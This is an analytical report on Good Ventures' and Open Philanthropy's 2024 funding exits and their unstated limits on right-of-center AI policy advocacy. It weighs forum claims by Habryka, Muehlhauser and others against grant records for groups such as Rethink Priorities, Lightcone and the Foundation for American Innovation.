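LessWrong and SPARC had the best results in this table, and Habryka says both became ineligible. The survey was four years old by the time of the announcement and was only one of the things Open Philanthropy considered, and SPARC's low cost partly reflected its volunteers' unpaid work. But a donor trying to remove its least effective grants would probably not have started with these two. Habryka also believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. This fits Good Ventures' statement that the cuts did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

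### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities had a very different experience, although it studied wild animals, shrimp, insects and digital minds, and so worked in nearly every area that Good Ventures was known to be avoiding. Greig and Behman (2024) told donors in *Rethink Priorities funding needs* that Open Philanthropy would keep funding the organization's core work on farmed animals at the same level and exclude only projects on invertebrates and wild animals. Waldhorn's *Rethink Priorities Animal Welfare Department* (2024) gives the same terms. Most people would expect a foundation to leave a sub-cause in this way.

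Rethink expected to spend $10.3 million in 2024, a quarter of it (about $2.6 million) on animal welfare. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of Rethink's invertebrate and wild animal work during the previous 18 months. Rethink was now seeking $920,000 to keep its nine-person animal team going for at least a year. The $920,000 was a fundraising goal and does not measure how much Good Ventures had withdrawn. In the November thread, Rethink also reported losing significant funding for research on digital minds, but it called this estimate speculative.

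The grantees disagree about whether Open Philanthropy had funded Rethink's work on wild animals. Wild Animal Initiative wrote in its update that Rethink had received no Open Philanthropy money for wild animal welfare, while Greig and Behman group wild animals with farmed invertebrates as work that Open Philanthropy mostly supported. Both accounts could be roughly right if nearly all of this money went to invertebrates. Waldhorn later described wild animals as the least funded part of the department's work.

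Good Ventures also supported Rethink's AI work that year. Grantable's *Rethink Priorities*, a page of collected grant data, shows $828,049 from the foundation in 2024 for Rethink's Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and $335,000 for general support. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — General Support (2024)* shows a $2.1 million grant recommended in January 2024 for research programs across the organization, including that institute. Some of these figures may overlap, and Good Ventures may have committed all the money before June. Rethink's appeal for its 2026 budget is better evidence that the relationship survived, because it said Open Philanthropy would match up to $400,000 in gifts to Rethink's global health work.

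Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy could not fund organizations that wanted to think about whether AI systems are sentient. Rethink did think about this and kept much of its other support, which contradicts the broadest version of his claim. Good Ventures may well have had a blacklist of organizations in the rationalist community, but it apparently did not blacklist everyone who worked on an excluded topic.

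The difference probably comes from what the donors objected to. Moskovitz could act on his doubts about insect welfare by declining insect projects, but his objection to the rationalists concerned their whole community. Lightcone hosts that community online and in person, so a grant for any part of its work would have tied him to the community. Rethink may also have benefited from its accounting, since only about 11% of its funding was unrestricted and a donor could fairly easily fund one program without funding another. Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, by contrast, had been for general support.

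### How much of this was AI policy advocacy

None of the funding exits that grantees have confirmed involved an AI policy advocacy group, and most involved work on animals. Lightcone works on AI safety, and people debate AI policy on its forum, LessWrong, but running a forum and a conference venue is different from lobbying. A commenter wrote in June 2024 that some of the areas Good Ventures was leaving or not entering were "on the AI side", but did not name them.

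Habryka had a much longer list of people and groups that he thought Open Philanthropy would no longer fund. It included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a maker of small grants where Habryka was a fund manager. He also wrote that most of the policy work he was excited about could not get this money, but he did not say which work he meant. He said he was unsure about several cases. He wrote that he could think of nobody who had shaped the field and could still get this money, but later added that the researcher Carl Shulman was probably a counterexample. The list is a well-connected critic's impression of what the donors would not fund, and it does not show which groups lost a grant in 2024.

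The published percentages put an upper limit on how much existing grantees could have lost. If AI governance counted as a focus area, the exits removed less than $1 million of every $10 million Good Ventures was giving to it. But the figures leave out groups that had never received a grant. A rule against funding new conservative policy groups, for example, could have cost those groups millions of dollars without changing either percentage. The June announcement therefore provides very little evidence about whether caution kept money from AI advocates, because most of the relevant evidence concerns grants that Good Ventures never made.

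### Whether the cuts followed bad press

A forum commenter objected that Good Ventures' choices look strange if it mainly wanted to protect its reputation, since it kept funding the AI work that had drawn most of the criticism and dropped animal work that had hardly been in the news. The commenter could think of only one possible exception, Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that Open Philanthropy had paid for as a conference venue, but was not sure that its sale had anything to do with the new policy.

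Another commenter, who followed animal welfare closely, agreed that the animal areas had no history of bad publicity but said that people perceived them as risky. A third had discussed digital minds with educated friends outside EA, who found it very strange to spend money on the welfare of future machines. This commenter could easily imagine a hostile article about rich people in Silicon Valley putting imaginary minds ahead of real ones. A cautious donor might want to leave the field before such articles appear. But this defense could explain almost any cut, because critics can ridicule nearly everything a foundation does.

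The objection is weakest for the rationalist community, which had already attracted controversy. Manifest, which met at Lighthaven, had invited speakers whom critics considered racist. According to one commenter, news articles called Lighthaven an EA venue, even though Open Philanthropy was not funding it. Moskovitz's complaint about platforms was aimed at this community's norms. This was also the area where the exclusion covered whole organizations.

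So the cuts probably had more than one cause. Moskovitz's lack of conviction largely explains the decision on insects. On digital minds, he mentioned the impression such research might give of AI safety, but he also said that he cared about the subject and was fully occupied with AI safety. Concern about association is clearest in the case of the rationalists, though there it is hard to separate from moral disapproval. Counting the whole sum, up to $30 million a year, as money lost to reputational caution would therefore overstate the effect of that caution.

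### What Good Ventures reopened in October 2025

On October 1, 2025, about fifteen months after the announcement, Berger added an update below his original forum post saying that Good Ventures was now open to supporting Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds. Staff had not yet decided which program should handle this work or whether to invite applications. Good Ventures would also consider "a wider range" of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy. It would judge these case by case for now, and Berger hoped to offer clearer guidelines later.

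The phrase "a wider range" implies that Good Ventures had already been willing to consider some right-of-center AI policy work, but not all of it. The June 2024 announcement did not mention this restriction, though before the update Muehlhauser had acknowledged on the EA Forum that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy about limits of this kind.

Berger did not think the change was very large in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors and expected to find money for the most promising projects even if they did not suit Good Ventures. Case-by-case review is less predictable for applicants than an open program, since a new group has to start work before it knows whether its kind of project is acceptable. The update did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or rationalist community building, and neither organization appears to have announced a change in those areas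 since.

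## Whether Good Ventures refused to fund right-of-center AI policy groups

Open Philanthropy confirmed in November 2024 that Good Ventures had declined to fund some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. The confirmation followed a public argument over a much stronger claim, that no policy work even slightly to the right of center could get funding.

### The claim and the denial

Habryka made the claim on LessWrong in 2024, in the same comment that listed people and groups he thought Open Philanthropy would no longer fund. He wrote that, as far as he could "piece together from various things" he had heard, it did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He attributed this to Moskovitz being very active in the Democratic Party and wanting no connection with anything that looked right-wing. He expected AI policy groups to avoid the right, because a group that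 approached it might lose all its funding.

Habryka began by warning that he was more likely than usual to get things wrong, because he was speculating about public relations that he considered somewhat deceptive, though he was quite confident of the broad trends. Austin Chen, one of the people behind Manifund, reposted the passage, including the warning, on November 6 in the EA Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*.

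The next day, Zachary Robinson quoted the claim about right-of-center policy work and replied, "This is false." Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism and had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, so he was well placed to know, though he no longer worked there. He gave no example and did not return to the discussion. He did not deny that Open Philanthropy had grown reluctant to fund conservatives, or that Good Ventures had set limits.

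Robinson could have been right even if most of what Habryka believed was also right, because a single counterexample refutes a claim about "anything" in "any policy work". The sentence Robinson quoted was also about Open Philanthropy, not Good Ventures. If Open Philanthropy's staff were sending conservative proposals to other donors, they wanted someone to fund such work, whatever Good Ventures thought of it.

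Habryka asked for evidence, or at least to know who Robinson had talked to. He said that several people at or close to Open Philanthropy had agreed with him that it was very hesitant about anything "right-coded". He suggested Robinson could instead have written that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant about right-leaning political organizations but that Habryka's version was too strong. Eleven days later, an Open Philanthropy employee said something fairly close to that.

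In February 2026, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that it was odd that six readers had marked Robinson's denial as helpful, since it offered only an authority figure's reassurance. Chen, one of the six, said he had done so partly to thank Robinson for engaging at all, and that he still wished somebody would elaborate.

### What Muehlhauser confirmed

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy (lukeprog on the forum) wrote on November 14 that reducing AI risk through public policy was not inherently liberal or conservative, and that almost all the US work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He added that most people in AI policy, whoever funded them, were personally left of center and had mostly left-of-center contacts. He therefore considered work that engages conservatives "especially urgent and neglected", and he said his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects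 to several funders.

A commenter named Jason noticed that this passage did not mention Good Ventures. He reasoned that if the staff could recommend such projects to Good Ventures, their largest donor, they would probably have said so in such a carefully written post. He did not blame a donor for declining work that conflicted with its values, but he thought such an important funder should be open about what it would not support, because people plan their careers around what it funds. Someone who learned that Good Ventures would not fund a kind of work might decide to earn money to fund that work rather than do it themselves.

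Muehlhauser answered on November 19 that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were somewhat fuzzy and might shift, and that they were pretty far from the aversion Habryka had described.

He also didn't think the limits should affect people's plans much. His team had looked for right-of-center policy projects for years and had found only a few that seemed likely enough to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. "Millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars were available for this work, but strong proposals were scarce. He invited anyone who wanted to start or expand such a group to apply, though he could not guarantee a recommendation.

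David Mathers, another commenter, asked which kinds Muehlhauser meant by "some kinds". Muehlhauser, who had warned that he would have little time for comments, did not reply. An applicant therefore could not tell whether Good Ventures objected to a group's ties to the Republican Party, general politics, methods or positions on AI.

Muehlhauser's account is the best evidence because he worked on the team that made the recommendations and was acknowledging something awkward about its main donor, though only when asked. Habryka was confident that most readers of the original post had taken it to mean that Good Ventures had no substantial objection to right-of-center grants, and he thought this had done real harm to people's understanding.

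### Whether money or proposals were scarce

Habryka did not think other donors solved the problem. They declined most of what Open Philanthropy recommended to them, so a group that could not get money from Good Ventures had much poorer funding prospects. He called this "a large negative incentive" for founders who were considering working more with the right.

Habryka also doubted that a lack of good proposals was the bottleneck. He thought Muehlhauser's team rarely came across people who could do this work well, partly because of other choices Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had made. He knew of one or two right-of-center projects that had eventually found funding with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and he thought its involvement had been slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had not thought those projects were great opportunities, even though he counted being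 right of center in a project's favor. He asked Habryka to send good people to the open call for proposals.

Both of them could be right. Suppose 30 capable conservatives are thinking about starting an AI policy group, and six of them would write a proposal strong enough for Muehlhauser's team. If news of Good Ventures' limits discourages two-thirds of the 30 from applying, the team will see about two strong proposals instead of six. It finds donors for both and truthfully reports that money is not the bottleneck. The field has still lost about four groups, but nobody at Open Philanthropy can see this because their founders never applied.

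Neither of them had a count of the people discouraged. But Muehlhauser's team had apparently been searching since before mid-2023, when Habryka thought the donors' attitude began to change, so the limits probably do not explain the whole shortage. A field that recruited largely through EA and the universities would have had few conservatives even without the limits. Habryka could answer that Open Philanthropy had paid for much of that recruiting, though this would make the shortage a result of older decisions rather than reputational caution.

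The two also disagreed about Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Habryka estimated it was at least 95%, which Muehlhauser said was untrue, particularly for his own team. Habryka offered to bet that the 2024 share would be above 90%, excluding grants that other donors would have made anyway, but he allowed that it might be substantially lower in AI governance, which he knew less about. Open Philanthropy later estimated that other donors supplied about 15% of the total in 2024, which supports Muehlhauser on the raw figures. The estimate doesn't settle the bet, because nobody has worked out which of those donors' grants would have happened without Open Philanthropy.

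A few million dollars would fund a fair amount of work in this area. Open Philanthropy's two known grants to a right-leaning AI policy group averaged about $490,000, so $5 million would pay for ten grants of that size. But a founder leaving a job also wants to know who will renew the grant, and donors who turn down most recommendations can't offer much assurance that they will.

### Nonpartisan groups that meet Republicans

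The argument was partly about what "right of center" meant. The Horizon Institute for Public Service describes itself as nonpartisan, and its congressional fellows had worked for both Republicans and Democrats. Nobody in the discussion claimed it was conservative.

When someone on LessWrong raised Horizon as a counterexample, Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work and did not require groups to be on the left. He added that many of its staff would hate for AI policy to become polarized and would love to fund more organizations on the right, but that Moskovitz's constraints prevented them from doing so. This was much milder than his warning that a group could lose everything by approaching the right.

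He still thought the donors treated the parties differently. He guessed that if a former Horizon fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited Horizon, there was a decent chance Horizon's funding would be in danger, while a prominent Democrat could do the same without trouble. He knew of no case of this happening. He also believed Horizon was unusually safe for a cautious donor, because it looked professional, made few public statements and would probably accept almost any request about its messaging. A more outspoken group with the same mission might have found it harder to get money.

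Muehlhauser cited Horizon too, as an example of work that "engages with the right" and that Good Ventures funded directly. He expected its grantees to engage more with the right after the November 2024 elections, which gave Republicans the presidency and both houses of Congress.

Horizon is good evidence that Good Ventures would pay for contact with Republicans, but poor evidence about whether it would fund conservative organizations, which do different work. A fellow in a Republican senator's office can explain how AI systems work and help draft a bill. A conservative think tank can publicly argue to other conservatives, from shared principles, that their party should care about the problem.

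Another LessWrong commenter, who was more comfortable than Habryka with funders playing politics, thought many of the "bipartisan" projects Open Philanthropy supported were quite left-leaning. The commenter suggested asking what percentage of a group's staff were Republicans. The commenter acknowledged that some groups with a 90% Democratic staff did real bipartisan work, but said others had few Republican contacts and little interest in Republican ideas. The comment gave no figures for specific grantees.

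### Testing the claim against grants

Participants in the discussion proposed several counterexamples to Habryka's claim, but they overlooked the most relevant one, the Foundation for American Innovation.

| Grantee | What the grants paid for | Right of center in US politics? | AI policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civita | Conservative support for foreign aid in Norway | No, it works in Norway | No |
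| Niskanen Center | Immigration policy | Disputed | No |
| American Conservative Union Foundation | Conservative support for criminal justice reform | Yes | No |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Fellows in government and think tanks | No, nonpartisan | Yes |
| Foundation for American Innovation | AI safety policy research and advocacy | Yes | Yes |

Max Nadeau, who worked at Open Philanthropy, suggested Civita as a counterexample, quoting an Open Philanthropy page that described building "right-of-center support for aid" through Civita's work with conservative Norwegian lawmakers. Habryka was frustrated, because he had been talking about American politics, and "right of center" means something very different in Norway. Civita refutes what he literally wrote but not what he meant, since a grant in Norway would hardly trouble an American donor worried about his standing among Democrats.

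Another commenter pointed to three grants for the Niskanen Center's work on immigration. People from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, founded Niskanen, but the commenter described it as centrist with a libertarian bent and not definitely right-leaning. The grants are also an awkward test because a group that wants to make immigration easier would disagree with most Republicans.

The same commenter gave a much better example, the American Conservative Union, which hosts CPAC, the best-known annual gathering of American conservatives. Open Philanthropy first recommended $200,000 in 2016 for its criminal justice center under Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly. Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to build new political constituencies for reform, and thought Nolan could coordinate conservative supporters and increase Republican enthusiasm. Open Philanthropy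 (2017) recommended another $206,000 so that the center could keep its staff for the year. Good Ventures' *American Conservative Union Foundation* (2018) records a third grant, of $212,000. Good Ventures also lists grants of $225,000 in October 2019 and $150,000 in 2021.

The five grants totaled $993,000. They paid conservatives to persuade other conservatives, which is what Habryka and others wanted donors to do about AI. The grants stopped for a reason unrelated to party politics. In 2021, Open Philanthropy turned its whole criminal justice program into a separate organization, Just Impact, with $50 million to spend over three and a half years.

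A record of giving to conservatives can also help protect a donor's reputation. When a Fox News reporter examined Open Philanthropy's criminal justice giving for *Former progressive makes STUNNING admission on BLM*, a Coefficient Giving spokesperson brought up the American Conservative Union grants. Most of the criminal justice money had gone to progressive groups. The article acknowledged the conservative grants but gave a total of $612,000, well below the sum of the five grants. The donors would have to weigh the reputational benefit of such grants against any embarrassment among Democrats.

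Yet none of this shows what Good Ventures would fund in 2024. Habryka believed that its attitude had changed in mid-2023 or early 2024, after all the American Conservative Union grants. Those grants show that the donors had not always refused to work with conservatives, but they are also consistent with the donors becoming more cautious later.

### The Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a right-leaning technology think tank. *Foundation for American Innovation*, an index of mentions on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes an April 2025 notice that FAI and its economist Samuel Hammond were launching a conservative AI policy fellowship.

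In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant to FAI for policy research and advocacy to improve AI safety. Good Ventures lists the $552,500 grant among its own. So Good Ventures was then willing to fund AI advocacy by a right-of-center American group, a combination Habryka later thought impossible.

Open Philanthropy then recommended another $423,500 for FAI as an "exit grant", a final payment that gives a group time to adjust. It did not say why it was ending its support. Its staff may have been disappointed with FAI's work, or they may have thought a conservative think tank would do better with other donors. Good Ventures may also have decided that FAI fell outside its new limits. It is unclear whether Good Ventures funded this second grant.

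The dates fit the last explanation fairly well. If Good Ventures set its limits after June 2023 and before Muehlhauser mentioned them in November 2024, a group it had just funded could have become ineligible. The same thing happened to Lightcone, which also received an exit grant for part of its work in 2023 and later lost the rest of its support. But the matching dates are only suggestive, and funders often drop grantees for reasons unrelated to politics.

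A colleague's list that Muehlhauser posted in January 2025 also weakly suggests that the relationship did not end badly. It covered Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticized AI companies, and it included a post from Hammond's account. But the colleague had compiled it quickly and wrongly included two journalists whom Open Philanthropy had never funded, so the list does not prove that FAI was still a grantee.

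FAI is evidence against the simplest version of each side's account. Open Philanthropy had given almost $1 million in total to AI advocacy on the American right, but it chose to stop funding FAI, the clearest example of such a grantee.

### Why the search of 2024 grants settles little

To test his claim, Habryka gave OpenAI's language model o1-preview a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024 and asked whether any had gone to a right-of-center think tank or political organization in the United States. The model found none. Habryka acknowledged that the test was imperfect, and that less than a year of tighter limits might not have produced any counterexamples even if his claim was wrong.

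Jeff Kaufman, another forum user, suspected that the model was finding very little politics of any kind, so he asked for the same search for left-of-center groups. The model picked out 11 of 151 grants, about 7% by number and 4% by value. These included grants for two groups that campaign for more housing, a trade association for plant-based food companies, a project on economic policy in India, and advocacy for foreign aid in South Korea. Kaufman did not think the housing movement was clearly left or right, and he noticed that the model was classifying animal welfare and global health as left-wing causes. Habryka agreed that the model's answer wasn't great.

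None of the 11 grants was for AI policy. The model found no left-of-center or right-of-center AI policy groups, so its results don't show that Open Philanthropy favored one side in this field. This could be because nearly all the grantees were nonpartisan, as Muehlhauser claimed, or because the model could not infer a group's politics from its name and a line of description. If the spreadsheet included the exit grant to FAI, the model also missed the one grant it was supposed to find.

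Even a perfect search would have covered too little data to show bias. The latest of the 11 grants dated from June 2024, and Open Philanthropy usually published its grants some time after making them, so the spreadsheet may have covered only about half a year. If Open Philanthropy were unbiased and made an average of one grant a year to a right-of-center AI policy group, at random times, there would still be about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of finding none in six months.

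The main problem is that a list of grants omits everything the donors refused. A useful test would take right-of-center and nonpartisan proposals that the staff had rated equally good and compare how many of each Good Ventures funded. Only Open Philanthropy could have run this test, and the sample might have been tiny, since Muehlhauser's team had found only a few conservative projects it liked.

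### What the donors may have objected to

Moskovitz has explained his discomfort with the rationalists at length, but there is no comparable public explanation of the limit on right-of-center policy work. Habryka said that Moskovitz had made "relatively concrete statements" on the subject but did not quote any.

Chen's understanding was that the donors disliked the rationalist brand because it attracted people on the right. The commenter who brought up Niskanen similarly thought they objected to racist ideas in the rationalist community, such as those of some speakers at Manifest, and not to conservatism in general. A conservative group could address this objection by choosing its speakers and partners carefully, and the objection wouldn't apply to a group with no rationalist ties.

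This explains Lightcone's case much better than the policy limit does. Muehlhauser said the limit applied to a type of political advocacy and did not mention the rationalists in connection with it. When Good Ventures relaxed its position on right-of-center AI policy in October 2025, it announced no change for rationalist community building. If both exclusions had come from the same objection, they would probably have changed together.

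Habryka blamed Moskovitz's role in the Democratic Party. Moskovitz and Tuna pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Donald Trump. For the 2020 election, Habryka cited $24 million from Moskovitz in support of Joe Biden and $45 million from Asana. The two figures probably overlap, because campaign finance trackers often list employees' personal gifts under their employer's name. Either way, Moskovitz was one of the party's largest donors. Building up conservative organizations could have reduced his influence with his allies, and he had already said in June 2024 that he was running short of political influence, among other things.

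But he had been a large Democratic donor for years without setting this limit. Good Ventures began funding the American Conservative Union in 2016, the year of the pledge, and made further grants in 2019 and 2021, before and after the 2020 election. His party loyalty can therefore explain the limit only in combination with a later change. The 2024 election may have been that change, since he found his political work that year stressful and feared retribution for it. AI had also become a much more prominent political issue, so Democrats were more likely to notice whom he was funding to work on it.

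If Good Ventures turned down conservative applicants out of party loyalty, a better proposal would not have helped them much. They would have needed to find a different donor, or perhaps to apply in a less politically tense year.

Mathers thought the motive mattered morally. He had no problem with Good Ventures turning down right-wing ideas that it thought were bad. He found it "a lot dodgier" if Moskovitz was refusing work he had nothing against just to keep his influence with Democrats, and he somewhat suspected that this was happening. A LessWrong commenter defended even that, arguing that the result of a presidential election mattered so much more for AI safety than independent safety groups did that giving up some grants for more political influence was a reasonable trade. Habryka replied that a donor had extremely little influence over who won, and that good policy depended on far more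 than the winner's party. He also thought that quietly avoiding one of the two major parties meant people could no longer trust what they were told about where the money went.

Or the donors may have disagreed with what some groups wanted. The phrase "some kinds" of advocacy suggests a distinction between positions or methods, as does the case-by-case review that Good Ventures adopted in 2025. A right-of-center group might oppose nearly all AI regulation, for example, and a donor who wants regulation would also have turned down a left-wing group with the same views. A group turned down for its views could request funding for a project the donor agreed with, or try to change the donor's mind. It is hard to tell whether the donors disagreed with FAI in this way. One of its fellows, David Cowan, called the chipmaker Nvidia "a national security risk" in 2025, a concern shared by many AI safety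 advocates who want tighter controls on chip exports. But this is one fellow's opinion, expressed well after the exit grant.

Muehlhauser's wording also suggests that Good Ventures may have stepped back partly to protect the groups themselves, a possibility his critics mostly passed over. He said that Good Ventures did not consider itself the "right funder", and in his original post five days earlier he had mentioned that some organizations could achieve more with little or no money from Good Ventures. Opponents can easily attack a conservative group that depends on a famous Democratic donor, and Republican staff may wonder whose views they are hearing. If this was the reason, the remedy would be to find the groups conservative donors.

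Concern for the grantees can't be the whole explanation, though. The American Conservative Union took Good Ventures' money for five years, and the donors had not become more conservative when they relaxed the limits in October 2025. Political association was probably the main reason, because the limit depended on a group's political position and the rationalist explanation fits it badly. It is much less clear whether the donors were protecting Moskovitz's standing with Democrats or the grantees' standing with Republicans. Both may have mattered, and a refusal would have looked the same to the applicant either way.

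### Since the limits loosened

Muehlhauser had said that the boundaries might shift, and in October 2025 they did. There appears to be no clear public example since then of a Good Ventures grant to a right-of-center AI policy group. This is weak evidence that no such grant exists, because Coefficient Giving no longer keeps a central grants database and a conservative group might ask it not to publicize the money. Other large foundations have publicly funded such groups. Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* (2025) lists $1.7 million over two years to FAI for a project on the federal government, separate from its AI work.

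In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney had become its first managing director of public policy. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank that Open Philanthropy supported early on. He now oversees Coefficient Giving's work on US AI policy and its relations with the government, so he is responsible both for finding good policy groups and for managing what officials think of their funder.

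## How grantees and grant staff adapt to a donor's unstated limits

In a November 2024 reply, Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures would not fund "some kinds" of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, but he did not specify which kinds. A group unsure whether its work is excluded can apply and risk a refusal, or avoid any advocacy that might be excluded. A funder has a chilling effect when people avoid lawful and possibly useful work because they expect the funder to disapprove. This effect leaves little evidence because the funder never receives a proposal to reject.

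### How a few objections can stop many projects

When a donor objects to a few projects and gives few reasons, his staff have to predict what else he would object to, and they can easily drop harmless work. Applicants know even less than the staff. They notice who has lost funding, compare what grantmakers have told them, and guess where the limits are. Some then cut the risky part of a proposal or never write the proposal at all.

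Existing grantees have the most to lose. Suppose ten groups each receive $1 million a year from the same donor, and each is considering a side project that would do $30,000 more good than the work it would replace. The donor would object to only one of the projects, but the groups can't tell which, so each sees a 10% chance of an objection. If an objection would cost a group its whole grant, the expected loss is $100,000, and all ten sensibly drop their projects. If the donor published a list of what he objected to, nine would go ahead. Without a list, a group would have to be more than 97% sure he wouldn't object before the project was worth the risk.

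A grantee risks much less if the donor refuses only the project and keeps funding everything else. Grantees had seen both outcomes in 2024. Rethink Priorities lost its funding for invertebrate work but kept much of the rest, while Lightcone became ineligible altogether. A group that didn't know which outcome to expect had good reason to be careful.

Habryka thought grantees learned Open Philanthropy's limits mainly through hints. He wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that it would never state its constraints directly, because doing so could damage its reputation, and that groups that didn't "get the hint" would receive less and less funding. Several organizations had told him that Open Philanthropy staff strongly hinted they might lose all their funding if they started working in an excluded area. He didn't name them, and he told another commenter that he felt uncomfortable disclosing what he had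 heard in private. He did name FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit. He sensed that it resented pressure from Open Philanthropy to spend less time on research it considered important and more on bringing new people into the field. This account is secondhand, and he added that FAR AI depended on Open Philanthropy less than most.

Habryka also gave a firsthand example. He had spent years on two projects meant to bring more donors into the field, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. In June 2024, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund them and had discouraged him from working on them, partly through remarks in casual conversations. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear this, because he wanted more donors too. If Habryka's account is right, Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged a grantee from doing something their main donor wanted.

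But the staff may have had other reasons. Another commenter thought the natural funder for the two projects was Jaan Tallinn, whose money they were already distributing, and Habryka agreed that this was not a crazy view. Habryka also said he had stopped working on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy cut its funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong, so an ordinary refusal to fund explains part of what happened.

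### Who Habryka thought could still get money

According to Habryka, to get AI safety funding, applicants had to seem unlikely ever to embarrass the funder. That meant showing what Open Philanthropy considered good judgment in public, avoiding strange or controversial statements, and not annoying its allies or straining Moskovitz's relationships.

Habryka's claim that almost none of the field's founders could still get funding drew several objections. One researcher called it "obviously false", since many early figures now worked at AI companies or in government and didn't need grants. Habryka clarified that he meant they could not get money for the work they considered most important, though he thought many could get it for work Open Philanthropy wanted. In this version, funders steer people more than they exclude them. The revised claim is much harder to test, because few funders let grantees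 do exactly what they like.

Some of Habryka's narrower claims have held up better. A commenter thought a November 2024 grant to FABRIC, which runs the ESPR summer program, was a counterexample, then noticed that it was an exit grant. A few months before SPARC lost its funding, Habryka had put the chance of that at only 50%, and he later said he had been too optimistic about Open Philanthropy. He has also been too suspicious. Another commenter recalled that he had given a 20–25% chance to a theory of coordinated behavior behind the OpenAI board crisis, and Habryka agreed that the theory now looked mostly wrong. He is well informed but tends to take the worst explanation seriously, so his reports of particular decisions deserve more trust than his account of the motives behind them.

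### Why the limits stayed vague

Moskovitz chose to be "less legible" because explanations gave people more to attack. He anticipated being asked why Good Ventures had not communicated more thoroughly on the EA Forum, and answered that it had communicated there before. Debates over the borders of the new policy used up the time and energy he was trying to save.

An Open Philanthropy employee gave a different reason in a LessWrong discussion some time after mid-2023. Writing in a personal capacity, the employee agreed that the organization had published less about its thinking on advocacy than would be ideal, but said that an "increasingly adversarial environment" limited how open it could be without undermining its partners. This concern is fair, because if a funder publishes a list of political positions it won't support, opponents can use the list against the groups the funder still supports,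 and journalists can ask each group whether it met the funder's criteria.

Vagueness about a donor's limits mostly benefits the donor and harms other people. The employee's questioner pointed out that outsiders could see that Open Philanthropy wasn't funding some of the best-known advocacy groups, but not why. They could conclude that it considered advocacy a bad idea, disliked those particular groups, or hadn't got around to them. A LessWrong commenter argued that this uncertainty would be harmful even if all of Open Philanthropy's decisions had been correct. In the commenter's view, people waste effort working out how suspicious to be, those who raise concerns wear themselves out, and the community might take one to three years longer to agree on what is going on.

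A donor may not need to list every exclusion. In the example of the ten groups, he could remove most of the fear by promising that if he objected to one project, the rest of the group's grant would be safe. Critics would learn very little about his opinions from such a promise. But he could not honestly make it to groups like Lightcone, where the donor objected to the community the group served.

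### What Moskovitz conceded

Later in the June 2024 discussion, Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't been aiming for this and would try to mitigate it if he could. Habryka thanked him and offered to send examples as he came across them, without expecting a reply.

Moskovitz's acknowledgment of a chilling effect is the most direct by anyone on the donor's side, but he and Habryka were discussing Open Philanthropy's own employees. Moskovitz had just said that many of them agreed with Habryka rather than with him and wanted to keep working with Lightcone, and that as far as he knew nobody had been fired over it. He based the acknowledgment on Habryka's impression of how the staff felt, which he trusted more than his own because he didn't work in their office. It therefore doesn't independently confirm what Habryka had said or establish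 that any grantee gave up a policy project.

### Did Open Philanthropy discourage people from talking to policymakers?

The most serious allegation about advocacy came from the LessWrong commenter who had suggested counting the Republicans on a group's staff. In a 2024 reply to Habryka, the commenter wrote that they had seen Open Philanthropy "attempt to block or restrain" several efforts to explain AI risk to policymakers in plain terms. They understood its reasons to be that the messengers were too inexperienced and that too much could go wrong. They also thought that people in Open Philanthropy's circle were expected to check with others before acting, and got more criticism for acting than for doing nothing. The commenter added that the blocking had become less severe over time, perhaps because Open Philanthropy had changed its mind or because such projects had found money elsewhere.

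The critic didn't identify any of the blocked projects or explain what blocking involved, which could have been anything from a threat to withdraw a grant to a skeptical comment on a draft plan. The critic also suspected that the Center for AI Safety would never have organized its 2023 statement on extinction risk, which leading scientists and AI executives signed, if its director had been deep in Open Philanthropy's circle. This is a poor example, because Open Philanthropy had given the center a large grant the year before, and the money evidently didn't stop it from speaking bluntly.

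The center also approved an early attempt at direct outreach, a trip that Akash Wasil proposed himself. *Speaking to Congressional Staffers About AI Risk* describes the 50 to 70 or so meetings he held with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. He had first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and the few who had did not discuss AI risk. Many told him that such work was important and very neglected, but he also worried that someone might do harm by handling it poorly.

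Wasil's experience supports part of the criticism. The field was trying to influence the government but had hardly spoken to it, and at least some people in the field thought a newcomer should get approval first. He also described a further step he had not taken, writing up his reasoning and the risks and sending the document to some effective altruists. One reader replied that they were "internally screaming" at the idea. But in this part of his account, no funder tells him to stop, and he got dozens of meetings within two months. His account and the critic's may not be independent evidence, since few people were doing this work and both may be describing some of the same efforts.

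Similar advice circulated in Britain. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI wrote in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* in February 2026 that many experts had warned the group against raising extinction with politicians. They thought politicians could not discuss the subject without looking extreme, and some recommended "current issues" instead. ControlAI raised it anyway, briefed more than 150 lawmakers in a little over a year, and persuaded 112 to support its campaign for binding regulation.

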